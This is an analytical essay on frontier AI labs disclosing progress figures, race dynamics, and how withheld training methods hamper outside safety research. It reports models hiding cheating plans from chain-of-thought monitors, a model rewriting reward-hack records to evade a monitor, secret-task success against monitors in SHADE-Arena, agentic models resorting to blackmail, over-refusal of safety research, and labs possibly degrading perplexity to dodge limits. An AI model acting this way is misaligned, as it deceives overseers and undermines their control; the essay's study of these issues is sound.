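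I'm not so sure, because their own figures show that most of the American buildup came afterwards. The United States had 40 missiles when it discovered that it was ahead, and more than 1,000 four years later, in 1965. Some of the increase came from earlier orders, but learning the true figure clearly didn't stop the race. The episode better supports the narrower point that a rival's unverified claims about its own progress are worth very little.

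Two other cases in the paper support its argument more directly. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was a public demonstration in a close race, and it made President Eisenhower hurry a satellite programme he had given low priority. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 onwards, and its rivals did not start programmes in response. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, and each has other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, could hardly have afforded to race.

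### OpenAI publishes its log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with the figures it uses internally to track pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times reports that frontier laboratories usually treat such numbers as trade secrets. Pachocki admitted that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought this mattered less than the urgent need for shared safety measures. He did not say how OpenAI had achieved the improvements in these figures.

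The figures are log-perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts a text it has not seen before:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. A model that was always certain and right would score 0. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code.

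GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models have scored below 0.8, which Pachocki associates with large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He writes that when OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. He expects further important capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects AI to start producing major advances in pretraining, perhaps as early as 2027, and thinks safety research is unlikely to keep up with them.

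In an essay, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's chain of thought. Sam Altman called the essay "the most important thing" OpenAI had published in a while. PYMNTS, a business news site, pointed out that it set no first limit and no date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters also noted that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

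Microsoft replied with its own figure. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, as saying that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission. That is close to the score of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released earlier in 2026. The two scores are directly comparable because both companies split text into tokens the same way.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
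|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The last column is the exponential of minus the log-perplexity, a kind of average. A rise from 37% to 47% looks small next to the difference between the first ChatGPT and a system that does original mathematics, which is partly why outsiders would find it hard to guess what a given score means.

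Microsoft had already disclosed more about its method than OpenAI had. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time, and that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. A competitor can combine these facts with the score to estimate how much compute Microsoft's methods need to reach 0.819, and compare those methods with its own. It can't do that for OpenAI, which published the scores without the compute. It is therefore safest to publish a progress figure without details of the training run.

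Microsoft is also an unusual case because it holds shares in OpenAI and has a licence to its technology until 2032. When Mowshowitz wrote on 30 November, neither Anthropic nor Google had published comparable figures, and he called on both to do so. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might also fear lawsuits over a number it had left out of its share prospectus.

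Earlier in 2026, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. In a report released on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic allowed METR to publish the conclusion but redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the causes of the speedup would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

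Both companies disclosed something about their progress while withholding their methods, and they differed in what they disclosed. OpenAI's figures are more useful to an outsider following the pace from one model to the next, but METR looked at the evidence behind Anthropic's.

### What the figures miss, and what they give away

Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses, and it is a serious one. Mowshowitz points out that in Pachocki's own data, GPT-4 differs little on this measure from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI invented reasoning models in that period, and its progress came almost entirely from post-training. Pretraining only began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

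Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 by its models' log-perplexity would have thought it had stalled, and a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would not have stopped o1.

The same curve gives competitors a hint about method. A company that had concluded from the GPT-4 years that pretraining was exhausted now knows that OpenAI found a way to get further gains from it, and roughly when. OpenAI adds that AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to its latest models. None of this explains how to reproduce the results, but a developer probably can't publish detailed progress figures over time without revealing a little about which direction worked.

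Some of the apparent progress might not be real. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but accepts that he might be.

Differences in tokenization are a bigger problem when comparing companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their per-token score. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, and each model's −ln p terms total 200. A model that splits the text into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while one that uses 320 tokens scores 0.625. That would put the second model past Pachocki's next window although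 it is no better.

This is easy to fix in principle. Dividing by text length instead of token count gives both models about 0.29 bits per byte, and Suleyman suggested reporting scores that way. Taylor and McCoy had already proposed another correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* and tested it on 19 models. Several OpenAI employees also replied that adjusting for tokens was not hard. Davidmanheim complained that other companies shouldn't have to explain why a rule must be adjusted to be fair to them.

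Companies would also need a common test text. OpenAI's internal code favours a model trained for OpenAI's kind of programming, and OpenAI can't give the code to every competitor and still keep it secret. But developers could train on a public text.

A developer could also cheat in the other direction, by making a model look weaker than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would be easy to worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. A company near a limit would have a strong incentive to do this. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging performance on a given test set would be trivial, but he thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives.

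It isn't clear that lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics. Mowshowitz accepts that the two came together, but points out that nearly everything about these models improves over time. PYMNTS reported a related point from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

### Calming a race or provoking one

OpenAI's disclosure doesn't fit either of the race models well, because only OpenAI disclosed. Microsoft now knows that its base model is behind OpenAI's best. Anthropic and Google know at least roughly where OpenAI stands, while OpenAI still has to guess about them. If Anthropic is well ahead, it has learned that it has room to be more careful. If it is slightly behind, it has learned that a little more speed might be enough to overtake. OpenAI can't tell which is true, so it can't relax.

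The measure's technical faults probably make it less likely to provoke racing. Without OpenAI's test text, Anthropic can't place itself precisely on OpenAI's scale, so two companies are less likely to learn from the figures that they are level. A standard that everyone could use would make precise comparison possible, which would help an agreement but worsen an unregulated race.

Judging by the models and the history, progress figures calm a race when they correct an exaggerated fear, when they show a large gap and the follower isn't too hostile, and when rivals believe them. They are most likely to provoke a race when the competitors are close, expect a small lead to be decisive, and have not agreed on what to do. A demonstration that something new is possible is also provocative, as Sputnik was, and as DeepSeek's R1 was for American investors and officials in January 2025.

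The conditions that worry Pachocki are close to those in which learning about a rival's progress speeds the race. Boaz Barak of OpenAI summarised the danger as a loop, in which clever ideas lower the perplexity, and better models then have more clever ideas. Such a loop could make a small lead grow quickly, which would make the race more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result would then favour hiding progress just when everyone most needs to know about it. An agreed limit could change this. A developer that learns its rival is close would also learn whether the rival is complying, and it would have less reason to speed up if neither could go past the limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues did not model agreements, but they expect information to play a different role under them, because each side can make its own restraint depend on the other's.

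Developers could agree on some limits without publishing progress figures. The draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team limits training compute, which inspectors can check by counting chips. Stein-Perlman also prefers limits on compute, and his second choice is a required delay before a company uses a new model. But governments would have to keep lowering a compute limit as methods improve, and they would need a measure of progress to know by how much, even if only the inspectors see it.

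A limit on perplexity has one practical advantage over a limit on test scores. Developers can forecast the log-perplexity of a large run from small ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they would know before paying for the run whether the model would cross the limit. Nobody can forecast with similar confidence which new skills the model will have.

The end of a limit is a harder problem. While the leader waits at the line, its followers visibly catch up. This is the worst possible position in Armstrong's model, because the safety level under public information is Δ/h, and Δ, the leader's advantage, is now close to zero. A leader that kept its methods secret during the wait would still have an advantage when the race resumed, so withholding methods might make leaders more willing to accept a limit. But Stein-Perlman warns that companies would keep finding better methods while their models stood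 still, and he thinks the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole those methods. Pachocki proposes a series of limits, each with its own conditions, so that lifting one would not start an unrestricted race. This works only if companies can satisfy the conditions, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to go on.

Perhaps a leader should also sometimes offer its methods in exchange for restraint. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest similar deals for laggards in other races. For AI, it is difficult to find a method that is useful enough to be worth the trade but doesn't also help the laggard build dangerous systems. Nuclear power has the same problem, since enrichment plants that make reactor fuel can also make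 material for bombs.

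## What withholding costs safety research outside the laboratories

A developer that hides its training methods from rivals also hides them from the academics and nonprofit researchers who look for faults in its models. These researchers can usually prompt a model and study its answers. But some faults come from its training, and the answers alone rarely show the cause.

### What a finished model doesn't reveal

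Safety researchers read a model's chain of thought to catch it planning something harmful. This works best if training doesn't directly reward or penalize the chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt at a task. If the grader lowers the score when the chain of thought shows a plan to cheat, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat without writing down the plan, and its reasoning will look clean in both cases.

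Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had caused this kind of exposure, letting the reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether it had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI-risk nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two previous exposures at Anthropic, one of them caused by a miscommunication.

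Redwood thought that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance that none of the 100 samples would contain it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. Outsiders can't make this check because they never see this data.

Outside researchers also can't reliably infer from a model whether its developer graded its reasoning during training. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later disclosed that an automated scan had found graders reading the chain of thought in some of its training too, including 1.5% of the recorded attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

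OpenAI argued that this had probably done little harm. Its graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and a measure of how easily a monitor can follow the models' reasoning stayed about the same. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and the reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. Much of the remaining doubt is about the amount of reinforcement learning, because an effect on the grader that is too weak to measure could still change the model if training repeated it often enough. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them went through the affected grader, and seeing the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the amount of training that pushed against the chain of thought would be

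10^13 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10^9 tokens

The reviewer thought this could exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training makes a chain of thought unreliable. OpenAI knows the true figure but left it out because the scale of its reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive. The amount of compute is part of a training method, so this is a clear case of a withheld method preventing an outside expert from settling a safety question. OpenAI did revise its post to answer other questions from the reviewer, and it ran its own experiments. All but one of these put more samples under pressure than the accident had. The reviewer found them convincing for the traits OpenAI tested, but they didn't cover rarer ones, such as a model's occasional mention of goals its developer never intended.

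Outsiders also can't tell whether a model was trained on a test. Suppose a model passes 80% of the questions in a safety test, but 30% of the questions were in its training data and it passes all of those. Its pass rate on the rest is (0.80 − 0.30)/0.70, or 71%. Test writers often include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their data and remove it. Anthropic says that it used canary strings to keep public alignment tests out of Mythos Preview's training, and that it built no close copies of its alignment tests to train on. These are sensible precautions, but the public can't verify them, and Anthropic redacted a footnote on this point to protect its intellectual property. Most companies disclose even less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of 13 developers disclosed how much their training data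 overlapped with their capability tests.

The right fix for a bad behaviour depends on which stage of training produced it. Some Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests where they acted as agents. Anthropic believes that they picked this up in pretraining and that post-training didn't suppress it enough. If reinforcement learning had been rewarding blackmail, Anthropic would have needed to correct the reward. Instead it spent several months developing a remedy, which included new training data very unlike the test. In another case, a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic found that the model had learned to refuse prompts written in a certain style because of an imbalance between datasets meant to make agents safer. An outsider could have discovered the effect of the style by experimenting with prompts, but not the imbalance that caused it.

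Published safety results are hard to repeat, too. According to Wan and colleagues, none of the 13 companies published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce its tests of safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM met the other four criteria on safeguards, so they did report how well their safeguards worked. Test code and prompts are not part of a training method, so the argument for withholding methods doesn't justify keeping them secret. A developer would need a separate reason, such as the risk that a test would teach attackers how to get past a safeguard.

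### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. For the 2025 edition, they used the public record to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model, such as whether the company had disclosed the compute for its final training run. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct the record or add to it, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

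The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned no more than 3 of the 34 points for what went into their models. The pattern is clearer by topic:

| Company | Acquiring data | Compute | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
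| Google | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

OpenAI and Anthropic say little about data and compute but a good deal about safety, roughly the division Bostrom favoured. DeepSeek and Meta, which released their models' weights, say more about compute but much less about risks and safeguards. Outsiders can therefore learn little from open weights about how a company judged its model to be safe.

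The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to almost its 2023 level of 37. That drop overstates the change in transparency, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the questions, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Still, companies became less forthcoming in some ways. Seven prepared reports for the index, compared with 14 the year before. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a drop too large for the new questions to explain entirely.

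The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered its results. Similarly, Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports from a separate Stanford survey that developers rarely release their training code.

Wan and colleagues attribute companies' silence about data partly to copyright lawsuits and their silence about compute to competition. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly every question if it chooses to, but IBM is a weak comparison for OpenAI. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, whereas a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions, so a rival would learn much less from IBM's training methods.

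### The lesson from computer security

Experts in cryptography and computer security have argued about secrecy for more than a century. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition.

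Critics of secrecy in computer security accept that hiding a design makes an attack somewhat harder. They object to relying on it because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and designers who trust in secrecy become overconfident and lose the help of outsiders who might have found the flaw first. Over time, the field has built institutions around such help. Companies pay strangers to report bugs, and the US standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through competitions in which every entrant must publish its full design.

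Hall and colleagues' longest example is anonymising personal data. Organisations once removed names from records such as Netflix viewing histories and published the rest, believing this was safe. Researchers then identified some of the people. Organisations became more cautious, and other researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much a dataset reveals about any one person. The example supports public scrutiny, since the companies' own checks had missed the problem, but it also supports caution, because nobody could take back the published data.

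Hall and colleagues favour graded disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and the public after the maker has had time to fix it. They don't want developers to publish every detail.

The comparison with computer security has several limits. Training data shapes everything a model does, so outsiders can't fully analyse a model without it, but the data may contain private information. Publishing the measure that a system optimises can invite people to game it. Fears of an existential risk from spreading the technology also have no counterpart in computer security. This last difference matters most for training methods, because a careless laboratory can use a good training recipe to build a dangerous model, whereas a good cipher design lets its readers protect messages.

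AI flaws are harder to repair than most software bugs, so some researchers prefer to compare AI with biosecurity rather than computer security. Even in computer security, openness helps only if people study what has been opened and developers fix the flaws they find. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux et al., 2025) uses game theory to show that transparency and security can conflict when attackers are trying to fool a model. Computer security therefore offers a strong argument for publishing faults, tests and safeguards, but a much weaker one for publishing training methods.

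### Safety findings that stay inside the companies

Developers don't publish all their safety work either. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work, by which he meant work on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons, was unpublished and that it "really should do more to get it out there". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said it did publish most of its research on existential risk, but added that he might be better than his colleagues at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance to such research on several projects. A former policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish research that raised a problem without offering a solution.

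The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals' on capability or safety. Two senior Anthropic researchers said staff there were generally free to publish safety work but weighed its usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

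This evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of people, some of them anonymous, and nobody has counted the unpublished findings. *On closed-door AI safety research* states confidently only that the companies keep some safety research internal, and suggests that ordinary reasons, such as lack of time, explain most of it. It also describes commercial reasons, such as selling a model as the safest or avoiding criticism for not using a safeguard that the company considers too expensive. In interviews about self-driving cars, Sandhaus and colleagues similarly found that companies treated crash data as a competitive advantage.

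Hoarding safety techniques is hard to defend with the reasons developers give for withholding training methods. If a careful leader fears that a careless rival will build a dangerous system, the leader should want the rival to have its safeguards. Otherwise, the rival might release a model that the leader knew how to make safer. The post suggests that withholding safety research could have a benefit, because a rival would have to hire its own safety team and would have less capacity for making models more capable. That helps only if customers or regulators demand safety.

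There is another reason to withhold even findings that look harmless. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has warned that a model trained on published descriptions of misbehaving AIs might come to behave like them. Developers could remove papers containing such descriptions from their training data while leaving them available to human readers.

### Whether open models can fill the gap

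Defenders of secrecy can reply that outsiders don't need frontier recipes, because they can study open models and because laboratories publish plenty of safety research. Some fully open models exist. Ai2 published the recipe for OLMo-2 in enough detail for Patel and Han to train small models with it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that released its model's weights, data and training code. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can inspect the internals of models released without that information, but they still struggle to trace a behaviour to its cause in training.

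Some findings carry over to frontier models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to write insecure code, a narrow kind of bad behaviour, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, in one of OpenAI's models and in an open-weight model from Alibaba. Anthropic now checks for it in its frontier training. It tested its monitoring on datasets that earlier research had linked to emergent misalignment, and the monitoring reliably caught all of them.

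Other findings may not carry over to frontier models. The published experiments on how training damages a chain of thought used much less reinforcement learning than OpenAI probably did. Anthropic has the same problem with its own models. When it deliberately tried to train misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4, small changes to its normal process did not easily produce a model with subtle or consistent bad goals. It says that Mythos Preview's much greater ability "significantly limits" its confidence that this result still holds. Academics working with older, weaker models have even less reason to be confident that their results apply to the newest ones.

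Some dangerous abilities also appear first at the frontier. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. When the models reasoned at length, earlier versions of Claude succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. Researchers can't study how an ability works in a model that doesn't have it. Open models trail by roughly four to eight months, so outsiders may get a comparable model fairly soon, but by then the developers will have moved on to the next one.

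Laboratories do publish important safety work on their best models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues presented a way to measure whether a model behaves well only because it expects a reward. Several of them work at Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the rest at OpenAI. OpenAI has also studied when its frontier models reason about being in a test, which can make safety test results misleading. Such papers answer much of the complaint that secrecy stops safety research. But the company decides which questions to study and which outsiders to work with, and it has little reason to study questions whose answers would embarrass it.

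Secrecy hurts outside safety researchers mainly by keeping them from learning simple facts about training, such as whether a grader was given the model's reasoning. Publishing every recipe would not make them equal to the laboratories, since few outsiders could afford to repeat a frontier training run.

### Safety methods that also raise capability

Some methods serve both safety and capability, and the usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that profits from the chatbots RLHF made possible led to more capabilities research.

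Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, reviewed its effects in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. He accepted that it had made AI more useful and attracted investment, but thought it had sped up progress only fairly slightly, because companies would soon have found something similar. He also argued that withholding it would have led people to underestimate language models for longer, making the change more sudden when they found out. In his view, safety researchers needed a simple method like this before they could work on harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people can't check.

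His critics doubt that a few extra years of safety research justified a faster race. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as capability. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam results, so it mostly made the model easier to use, and therefore easier to sell. Publishing RLHF did little harm if the main danger is that a weak group will gain a dangerous skill, but it may have done a great deal if the main danger is that commercial success speeds up the whole industry.

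Christiano's reasoning supports publishing a safety method unless the harm from faster AI progress would outweigh the safety benefit, after allowing for how soon others would have found the method. His critics' reasoning supports withholding a safety method if it also makes models much more profitable.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took up the same question in 2023 for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what calculations a neural network performs. Understanding a network might help someone detect deception, but it might also help them design a better network. In a small example of the latter, the designers of H3, a 2022 alternative to the Transformer, tested it on a task taken from Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. Hobbhahn and Chan favoured publishing most interpretability research, while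 judging results with an obvious use for capabilities case by case and sharing the riskiest ones more narrowly.

Newer evidence suggests that the overlap has grown with reinforcement learning. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, is a safety problem because the model may also cheat its users. It also wastes compute, since the model learns the trick instead of the skill. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched its training environments for such loopholes and fixed many of them. During training, it watched for hacks it had missed. In a test, its monitor caught about 90% of known hacks often enough to rate them as severe. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the records of the caught hacks to make them harder to detect. With one attempt each, all of them were still rated as severe, but with up to 50 attempts, about 40% escaped that rating.

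These results help outsiders judge how far to trust the monitor, and they give a rival little help with training. A detailed guide to finding the loopholes would make a rival's models safer and more capable. Anthropic published the results and redacted some details about its environments, which is reasonable. Its stated rule is to redact information that would raise the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive information if the public benefit doesn't justify releasing it. Anthropic itself judges whether the public benefit justifies release, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

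*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes a rule closer to Hobbhahn and Chan's. Companies would publish safety research by default, except for successful ways around safeguards and results that would clearly advance capabilities. The paper also suggests that independent third parties might decide which work a company must publish.

Deciding by individual facts instead of whole papers would avoid some of these disputes, because much of what outsiders need is not a method at all:

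| Question | What would help to answer it | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Did training reward or punish the chain of thought? | the share of episodes in which a grader saw it | almost nothing |
| How strong was that pressure? | the total amount of reinforcement learning | how much compute the leader thinks it is worth |
| Had the model seen the test? | the measured overlap with the training data | almost nothing |
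| Which stage caused a bad behaviour? | tests of the model after each stage, and an account of the data involved | a little from the tests, possibly much more from the data |
| Does a safeguard work as claimed? | the code and prompts for the test | little about training, though attackers might learn something |

The catastrophic-risk argument gives developers almost no reason to withhold the share of episodes or the overlap with tests, because neither would help a careless laboratory train a better model. The argument is stronger for the amount of reinforcement learning and the contents of the training data. But DeepSeek nearly matched o1, probably with much less compute, so even knowing the amount may help rivals less than developers assume.

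## Telling reviewers and governments without publishing the method

A developer can show an outside evaluator or a regulator how much reinforcement learning a model went through without informing careless laboratories, as long as the people who see the evidence keep it confidential. The public then has to trust those people, and in most of these arrangements the developer also decides how much they can disclose.

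### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most detailed example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in its own research, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop the speed-up.

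Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past algorithmic efficiency, and records of which staff had produced which improvements. METR also held about 15 interviews, which avoided the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests. Even so, METR learned things about compute and efficiency that rivals would very much like to know.

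METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

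Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the speed-up.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would therefore be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was less sure about late 2025, when other causes probably played a large part. People at Anthropic told METR that AI so far mostly assists researchers and does little research on its own.

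The earlier example of a growing lead assumed that the leader's pace doubled, and METR's estimate makes that assumption more believable. But METR examined only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show whether rivals have sped up as much.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including a detailed account of the data and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

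METR says that readers can't weigh this evidence themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so they must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important. This reliance matters more because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about what it meant. At 1.3 times the old pace, Anthropic would make about 16 months of progress in a year, and at three times it would make 36. Anyone trying to prepare would need to know which is closer to the truth, but outsiders have little evidence to tell them.

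Some of the weakest evidence is public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered such answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the whole company's. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the unpublished evidence is stronger, but only METR and Anthropic know whether that is right.

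### The roadmap defence

Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. He is the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In a post reprinted by ETV Bharat, he argued that giving other developers a "roadmap" would worsen the risks METR had described. He called the decision a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

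The earlier example of a growing lead shows how much a roadmap could help a follower. The leader began four months ahead and, because its research sped up first, ended eight months of progress ahead, which the follower could cover in four months. Suppose a published explanation had let the follower double its pace on the first day. The leader would have stayed four months of progress ahead, and the follower could have covered that in two months, half the time it needed without the roadmap.

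This assumes that the follower's weaker models were already good enough and that it lacked only the knowledge of how to use them. If the speed-up comes from the quality of the leader's models, the explanation is worth much less. METR's finding that AI works mainly as an assistant gives McCandlish some support, since another company could copy how that assistance is organised. The rivals best placed to copy it are other leading American companies, which already have good models, but they are not usually the careless developers that arguments for withholding describe.

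Rivals can also use the published conclusions to help plan their own research. Anyone can now read that Anthropic's speed-up didn't come from scaling compute faster, that AI probably caused most of it, and that METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months. Those findings are most of what a company needs to decide whether to spend more on AI research assistants.

McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions, risk and commercial sensitivity, but the redactions don't show which one applies to which passage. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Faster progress isn't obviously bad news for investors, so there is no particular reason to think the company hid the most embarrassing parts of the main finding. But the redactions would be just as unclear, and the share sale would still be planned, if the evidence were embarrassing.

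A report that Anthropic published in August, with a private version for METR, gives better reason for suspicion. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

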